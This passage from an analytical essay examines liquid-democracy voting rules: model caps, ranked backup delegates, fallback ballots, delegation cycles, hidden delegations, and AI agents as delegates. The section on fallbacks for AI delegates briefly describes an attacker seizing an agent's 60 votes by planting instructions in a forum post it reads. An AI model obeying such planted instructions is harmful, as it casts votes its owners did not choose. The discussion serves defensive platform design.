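A cap per model is meant to limit the effect of shared errors, but it would require better evidence of which model each agent uses. Operators could declare their model, and its developer could sign each answer to confirm this. That would be difficult with open models, which anyone can run on their own computer without the developer's knowledge. The platform would also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. It could give agents test questions and group those that make the same mistakes, but an operator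 might train its agents to answer those questions differently.

Even perfect identification might achieve little. If models' errors are as correlated as in Kohli's test, spreading the votes evenly over ten models instead of one would be equivalent to having only about 2.2 independent votes.

A cap per model could also penalize people for using popular software. If a personal agent follows its owner's instructions, the owner has made the decision, and cancelling that vote because 599 other people use the same model would be hard to justify. The case for a cap is stronger when agents use their own judgement, as they do when owners have no firm opinion. The platform could then return the votes above the cap to their owners and ask them to decide for themselves. It would have to rely on operators to report which votes the agents had decided, since the ballots look the same.

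A platform that cannot verify models could begin by capping the voting weight of each registered operator and publishing how many votes rely on each declared model. Members could then see when a large part of a result may depend on one model, although the counts would not include people who ask a chatbot for advice and then vote by hand.

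## Backup delegates, fallback ballots and hidden delegations

Caps and decay limit how much weight a delegate has, but they don't help people whose delegate never votes. When a super-voter doesn't vote, every vote they hold goes uncounted, and turnout among DAO delegates shows that this is common. A delegation cycle in which nobody votes also loses the votes of its members and of anyone whose chain leads into it. A platform can reduce these losses by asking people to name a backup delegate or to fill in a ballot that counts only if their delegation fails.

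### Choosing among backup delegates

According to *Unravelling multi-agent ranked delegations* (2021), Ford had already suggested that people submit a list of delegates, starting with the one they trust most. With such lists, several routes may lead from one person to somebody who votes, so the platform needs a rule for choosing a route. Brill and colleagues compare several rules, including these two:

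- Depth-first compares two routes step by step and takes the one with the higher-ranked delegate at the first step where they differ.
- Breadth-first takes the route with the fewest steps and uses the rankings only to break ties.

Suppose four members of the housing cooperative take part in the vote on the boiler. Ada votes yes and Emma votes no. Grace lists Hugo first and Ada second, while Hugo lists Grace first and Emma second.

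Grace's vote can go through Hugo to Emma or directly to Ada. The depth-first rule sends it to Emma because that route begins with Grace's first choice, Hugo. It sends Hugo's vote through Grace to Ada for the same reason. The breadth-first rule sends both votes directly, Grace's to Ada and Hugo's to Emma. Both rules produce a two-to-two tie, but each has a flaw.

Under depth-first, Grace's vote passes through Hugo to Emma, while Hugo's own vote goes to Ada. Grace can hardly hold Hugo responsible for a choice he didn't make for himself. Brill and colleagues call a rule confluent if all votes that pass through a person continue to the same delegate, and depth-first is not confluent. Depth-first can also penalise a delegate for receiving a vote. If Grace abstains, Hugo's vote goes to Emma, who wins two to one. If Grace takes part, Emma gains Grace's vote but loses Hugo's, and the result is a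 tie.

The breadth-first rule avoids both problems, but it lets voters gain influence by copying their delegate's vote instead of delegating. Suppose Grace votes yes herself instead of delegating to Ada. Hugo can now reach a voter in one step through Grace, whom he ranks above Emma, so his vote moves from Emma to Grace. The tie becomes a three-to-one win for yes, although Grace's own vote counts for the same side as before. Under a copy-robust rule, Ada and Grace would have the same combined weight either way.

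Brill and colleagues proved that a rule cannot be both confluent and copy-robust if it compares routes only by the rankings along them. Their BordaBranching rule has both properties because it chooses everybody's delegate together, minimising the sum of the ranks. In the example, it sends Grace's and Hugo's votes either both to Ada or both to Emma. Both solutions have the same sum, so the tie-breaking order decides whether the cooperative gets a new boiler. Brill and colleagues suggest that a random choice could avoid favouring anyone. *Addendum to our Theorem Regarding Preferential Delegation and Negative Voting Weight* (Behrens, 2015) lists seven criteria that no system of ranked delegation can meet together, among them equal treatment of direct voters and delegators.

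The choice of rule also affects concentration. In simulated networks of 1,000 people, about a fifth of whom voted, the largest share of the votes held by one voter averaged 2 percent under breadth-first, 7 percent under depth-first and 8 percent under BordaBranching. Depth-first also produced long chains, with the longest averaging 23 steps. Breadth-first kept chains short by using delegates whom people had ranked very low. On a Facebook network of 63,731 people, the lowest-ranked delegate it used was on average somebody's 42nd choice.

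A rule that adds up the ranks along each route and picks the route with the lowest total did well on both counts. Its largest share was also 2 percent, its longest chain averaged 5.5 steps, and on the Facebook network it went no lower than a seventh choice on average. The researchers simulated these rankings because they knew of no real data on ranked delegations.

### Cycles as insurance

A platform may not need to eliminate cycles. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) models platforms such as LiquidFeedback, where voting suspends a member's delegation. Each member votes with a fixed probability and has an opinion, represented as a position on a line, and a tolerance τ (tau), the greatest distance at which they would still want somebody to represent them. If a person at distance *d* casts a member's vote, the member's benefit is τ − *d*, and if nobody casts it,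 the benefit is zero.

Suppose Grace delegates to Hugo, who has named no delegate. Grace must find Hugo acceptable, or she would do better to name nobody. If acceptance is mutual, Hugo gains by delegating back to her, because his vote then counts when she votes and he doesn't. If each of them votes half the time, independently, the chance that Hugo's vote counts rises from 50 to 75 percent.

The researchers proved that if acceptance is mutual and nobody is certain to vote or to abstain, every connected group of two or more members in a Nash equilibrium contains exactly one cycle. An equilibrium does not always exist, even with three members, but a computer search found one in each of 20,000 random cases with mutual acceptance.

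In simulated groups of 20 to 200 members who voted about half the time on average, between 95 and 97 percent of votes counted in equilibrium. When the researchers broke each cycle at a random point, the figure fell to between 86 and 93 percent. These results support the LiquidFeedback developers' view that cycles can save votes.

The insurance is much weaker when people rarely vote. If ten members of a cycle each vote 5 percent of the time, all ten are absent from 60 percent of votes. The theorem also has little bearing on celebrities. A well-known delegate may have thousands of delegators but not want any of them as a representative, and without mutual acceptance a cycle need not form. Votes that depend on a super-voter may therefore have the least protection.

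### When the most popular delegates fail

Li and Pournaras's *Resilient Liquid Democracy* combines ranked delegates with fallback ballots. If a delegate does not vote, the platform tries the next one on the list. If none of them votes, it counts the delegator's own ballot.

They tested this on real ballots from three sources:

- The 2023 budget vote in Aarau provided 1,700 valid ballots. The main simulations used the 222 voters who had also answered surveys about themselves.
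- Pabulib, a collection of data on participatory budgeting, provided 20 elections from Warsaw, Amsterdam and Budapest, with 6,000 to 96,000 voters each.
- A 2022 survey provided the opinions of 60,000 US adults on 34 policies.

None of these people had delegated, so the researchers simulated the delegations. For Aarau, they estimated expertise from answers about political understanding, confidence and local ties. The top 10 percent became delegates, the next 40 percent voted for themselves, and the bottom half delegated. Delegators preferred delegates of a similar age and political position from the same district. For Pabulib, they had no such survey, so they used the number of projects a voter had approved as a stand-in for expertise.

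They then made 30 percent of the delegates fail, either at random or starting with those who held the most votes. The table shows the share of the electorate whose votes went uncounted:

| What delegators provide | Aarau, random failures | Aarau, most popular fail | Pabulib, most popular fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One delegate | 16.3% | 30.2% | 26.4% |
| Up to three ranked delegates | 10.3% | 20.8% | 17.1% |
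| Ranked delegates and a fallback ballot | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The last row follows from arithmetic. In an electorate of 1,000, the simulation has 100 delegates and 500 delegators, and 30 delegates fail. If each delegate has five delegators, the failures remove 30 × 6 = 180 votes, or 18 percent, close to the 17.6 percent that Li and Pournaras found for random failures on Pabulib. The 30 most popular delegates have more delegators than average, so their failure removes more votes. But if every delegator supplied a fallback ballot, only the 30 delegates' own votes are lost, or 3 percent. On Aarau, the 2.7 percent is six of the 222 voters.

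The 3 percent figure is the share of members who are delegates multiplied by the share of delegates who fail, so it is not a finding about how voters behave. If only 2 percent of members were delegates, the loss would be 0.6 percent.

The second and third delegates do not reduce the loss once everyone has a fallback ballot. Without fallback ballots, they reduce it a great deal. On Aarau, the loss fell from 30.2 to 7.7 percent when every delegator named three people. Even with fallback ballots, the extra delegates may still be useful to people who would rather have someone they trust vote for them than rely on their own uninformed ballot.

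The main weakness of fallback ballots is that people must fill them in, and many people delegate to avoid that work, since a budget ballot can list dozens of projects. Li and Pournaras found that the loss on Pabulib falls in a straight line from 17.1 percent when nobody supplies a fallback to 3.0 percent when everybody does. If one delegator in five supplies one, the loss is still about 14 percent. A standing instruction to vote for the status quo would be easier to provide, but it would favor whichever side opposes change.

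The rule for breaking cycles can also decide a close vote. In Li and Pournaras's system, each voter has a number, and the member of a cycle with the lowest number moves to their next choice. In the example with Grace and Hugo, yes wins by three to one if Grace's number is lower, and no wins by three to one if Hugo's is. Li and Pournaras write that the choice of member "does not affect correctness", but although the procedure works whichever member moves, the result of the vote can change. A random draw after voting closes would at least prevent anyone from exploiting the numbers.

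### What the accuracy figures measure

Li and Pournaras also report accuracy, which they define as agreement with the result if everyone had voted. They compare projects in pairs and count how often the same project comes out ahead in both results. This is a reasonable test of representation, but it doesn't measure whether the town funded the best projects. If experts recognised that a project most residents liked was bad, following the experts would lower the score.

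The least expert half of the Aarau voters were younger on average, and their absence changed four of the 16 funded projects. The next table shows how well different kinds of delegation restored the original result under the equal shares rule:

| Who represents the least expert half | Agreement with full participation |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 84.7% |
| Delegates who vote on their own preferences | 82.5% |
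| Delegates who cast the median ballot of those they represent | 85.0% |
| Delegates who hold an election among those they represent | 86.2% |
| Delegates who cast the average ballot of those they represent | 90.8% |

Delegates who voted on their own preferences produced slightly worse results than if the least expert half had abstained. For example, a free clothes exchange that was popular among the absent voters went unfunded in 98 percent of runs, because the delegates were older and gave it few points. Delegates who cast the average ballot restored its funding in every run.

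Delegates who follow their own preferences also helped little in the other data. Their effect on agreement was about zero in the median Pabulib election and ranged from a loss of 14 percent to a gain of 3 percent. In the US survey, they changed the majority on one of the 34 policies, for the worse by this measure.

The success of the average ballot is hard to generalise. Under the greedy rule, which ranks projects by total points, the average ballot automatically restores the original result. If Ada represents four people, counting their average ballot four times gives each project the same total as counting their four ballots separately. The gain under equal shares is not automatic, and the evidence for it comes from one set of 222 voters. Averaging also requires a ballot from everyone the delegate represents, and a platform that has all those ballots could count them directly.

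Measuring agreement makes the failure of popular delegates seem beneficial. Agreement on Aarau rose from 83.1 percent with no failures to 88.2 percent when the most popular 30 percent of delegates failed and every delegator had a fallback ballot, because more people's own ballots counted. Vote loss is therefore more informative than agreement for this experiment.

### Hiding delegations until the count

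Li and Pournaras's second remedy is to hide everyone's choice of delegate until voting closes, so that nobody can follow the crowd. It works as follows:

1. Each voter's software encrypts their list of delegates and their ballot, and posts the result on a public ledger. All the encrypted messages have the same length, so they don't reveal who delegated.
2. The software splits the decryption key among the members of a committee. A set number of them must combine their parts to recover it.
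3. Until the deadline, voters can replace what they posted. Only their last version counts.
4. After the deadline, the committee members publish their parts of the key. Anyone can then decrypt the votes, follow the delegations and check the count.

This also makes it harder to buy votes. A voter can delegate as a briber demands, prove it, and then secretly replace the delegation. The protection fails if the briber insists that the voter post only once, or waits to pay until the delegations become public.

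To estimate the effect of hiding, Li and Pournaras compared hidden choices with choices that depend on popularity. They multiply each delegate's similarity score by the popularity factor from Gölz and colleagues' model, here written (1 + *c*)ʰ, where *c* is the number of earlier delegators and *h* is the strength of herding. Suppose a delegator is choosing between a neighbour of the same age and politics, whose similarity score is 2, and someone 20 years older from another district, whose similarity score is 0.37. If choices are hidden, *h* is 0 and these scores don't change. If *h* is 1 and five people have already chosen the older delegate but nobody has chosen the neighbour, the older delegate's score rises to 2.2, slightly above the neighbour's.

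On Aarau, the most popular delegate received 14 percent of first-choice delegations when choices were hidden and 64 percent when *h* was 1.5. This made the failure of popular delegates more damaging, and with one delegate per person, the vote loss rose from 30.2 to 50.6 percent. When everyone supplied a fallback ballot, the loss stayed at about 3 percent, so hiding delegations reduces vote loss only where fallback ballots are missing.

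The difference was greater in a separate model with 150 members, where delegates could pass votes on. When choices were visible, nearly all the votes reached one person, so the effective number of delegates was about one. That number was about ten when choices were hidden, and the largest share of votes held by one person was about 24 percent.

These results depend on how strong the researchers assumed herding to be. They note that exponents in comparable online networks range from about 0 to 1.5, and that 70 percent of 47 social networks had an exponent below 1. Visible popularity could cause the collapse to a single delegate, which Gölz and colleagues also found with an exponent of 2, but these results don't establish whether it does so on real platforms. Li and Pournaras suggest estimating *h* from the public, dated records of delegations in DAOs, which would be the most useful next step.

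The model also assumes that hiding delegations removes herding completely. Delegates can still campaign and claim to be popular, though nobody can check their claims before the count. If the same people vote every month, last month's published delegations show who was popular, and herding can return. Li and Pournaras acknowledge that publication identifies the most important delegates for the next round.

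Secrecy also means that delegators can't learn how their delegate voted in time to overrule the choice, as they could on Google's platform, unless the delegate tells them privately.

### Fallbacks for AI delegates

Li and Pournaras write that their system applies to both human and machine delegates, although they tested it with neither. This seems right for outages, because the platform can detect when an agent submits no ballot by the deadline and use the next instruction. When voting in Event Horizon's pool on Arbitrum gradually fell to zero, such a rule could have moved the votes to other delegates.

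A wrong or manipulated vote does not trigger a fallback, because it looks like any other ballot. Fallbacks therefore make manipulating an agent more attractive to an attacker than shutting it down. Suppose an agent holds 60 votes and all 60 owners have supplied fallback ballots. If an attacker shuts the agent down before the deadline, the platform counts the owners' own ballots. But the attacker may control all 60 votes by planting instructions in a forum post that the agent reads.

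Backups are also much less useful if they fail together. If three agents are each unavailable 5 percent of the time, independently, all three are unavailable at once in about one vote in 8,000. If they all run on the same company's servers, one outage can disable all three, and this may happen in close to one vote in 20. Two agents that delegate to each other in a cycle are also poor backups for each other if they depend on the same provider. A safer list might start with an agent, continue with a person and end with a ballot that the owner filled in without the agent's help.

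Even backups from different companies do not protect against shared errors, because the platform consults the second agent only if the first is absent.

Hiding delegations has a similar limit. It stops agents from copying visible choices, but agents that share a model or a record can still separately pick the same delegate. In Li and Pournaras's simulations, delegators choose independently when delegations are hidden, so the figure of ten effective delegates may be far too high for such agents.

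### Returning uncertain votes to the owner

An agent could ask its owner to decide whenever it is unsure. Li and Pournaras compare delegation with "learning to defer", a machine learning method in which a model learns when to leave a decision to a human expert. They point out that this helps only if the expert does better than the model on the cases it hands over. Owners are the best judges of their own wishes on a matter of taste, but they may know even less than an uncertain agent about a technical question, and returning the vote could then make the group less accurate.

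Li and Pournaras did not test returning uncertain decisions to owners in voting, but a hypothetical example illustrates the effect. Suppose agents vote for 1,000 people and match the wishes of 850, or 85%. If the agents instead return the 200 votes they are least sure about, of which they would have matched 120, they match 730 of the remaining 800, or about 91%.

| What happens to the 200 returned votes | Votes that match the owner's wishes | Votes lost |
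|---|---|---|
| All owners answer | 930 | 0 |
| Half answer, and the agents decide the rest | 890 | 0 |
| Half answer, and the rest go uncounted | 830 | 100 |

If agents ask their owners how to vote and half of the owners don't answer, leaving those votes uncounted gives a worse result than never asking. The agent's best guess should therefore serve as the fallback vote, unless the owner prefers to abstain.

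The calculation also assumes that agents can detect when they are likely to be wrong. Qi and colleagues' test with US election profiles gives reason to doubt this, because Claude's answers hardly ever changed when they repeated a question, even when the answers were wrong. An agent that measured its uncertainty by repeating the question would have returned almost none of those votes, and a manipulated agent may be just as consistent.

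A platform could instead have a second agent, running on a different model, check each vote and ask the owner when the two disagree. This could catch an attack that works on only one of the models, but if both make the same mistake, the owner won't be asked.
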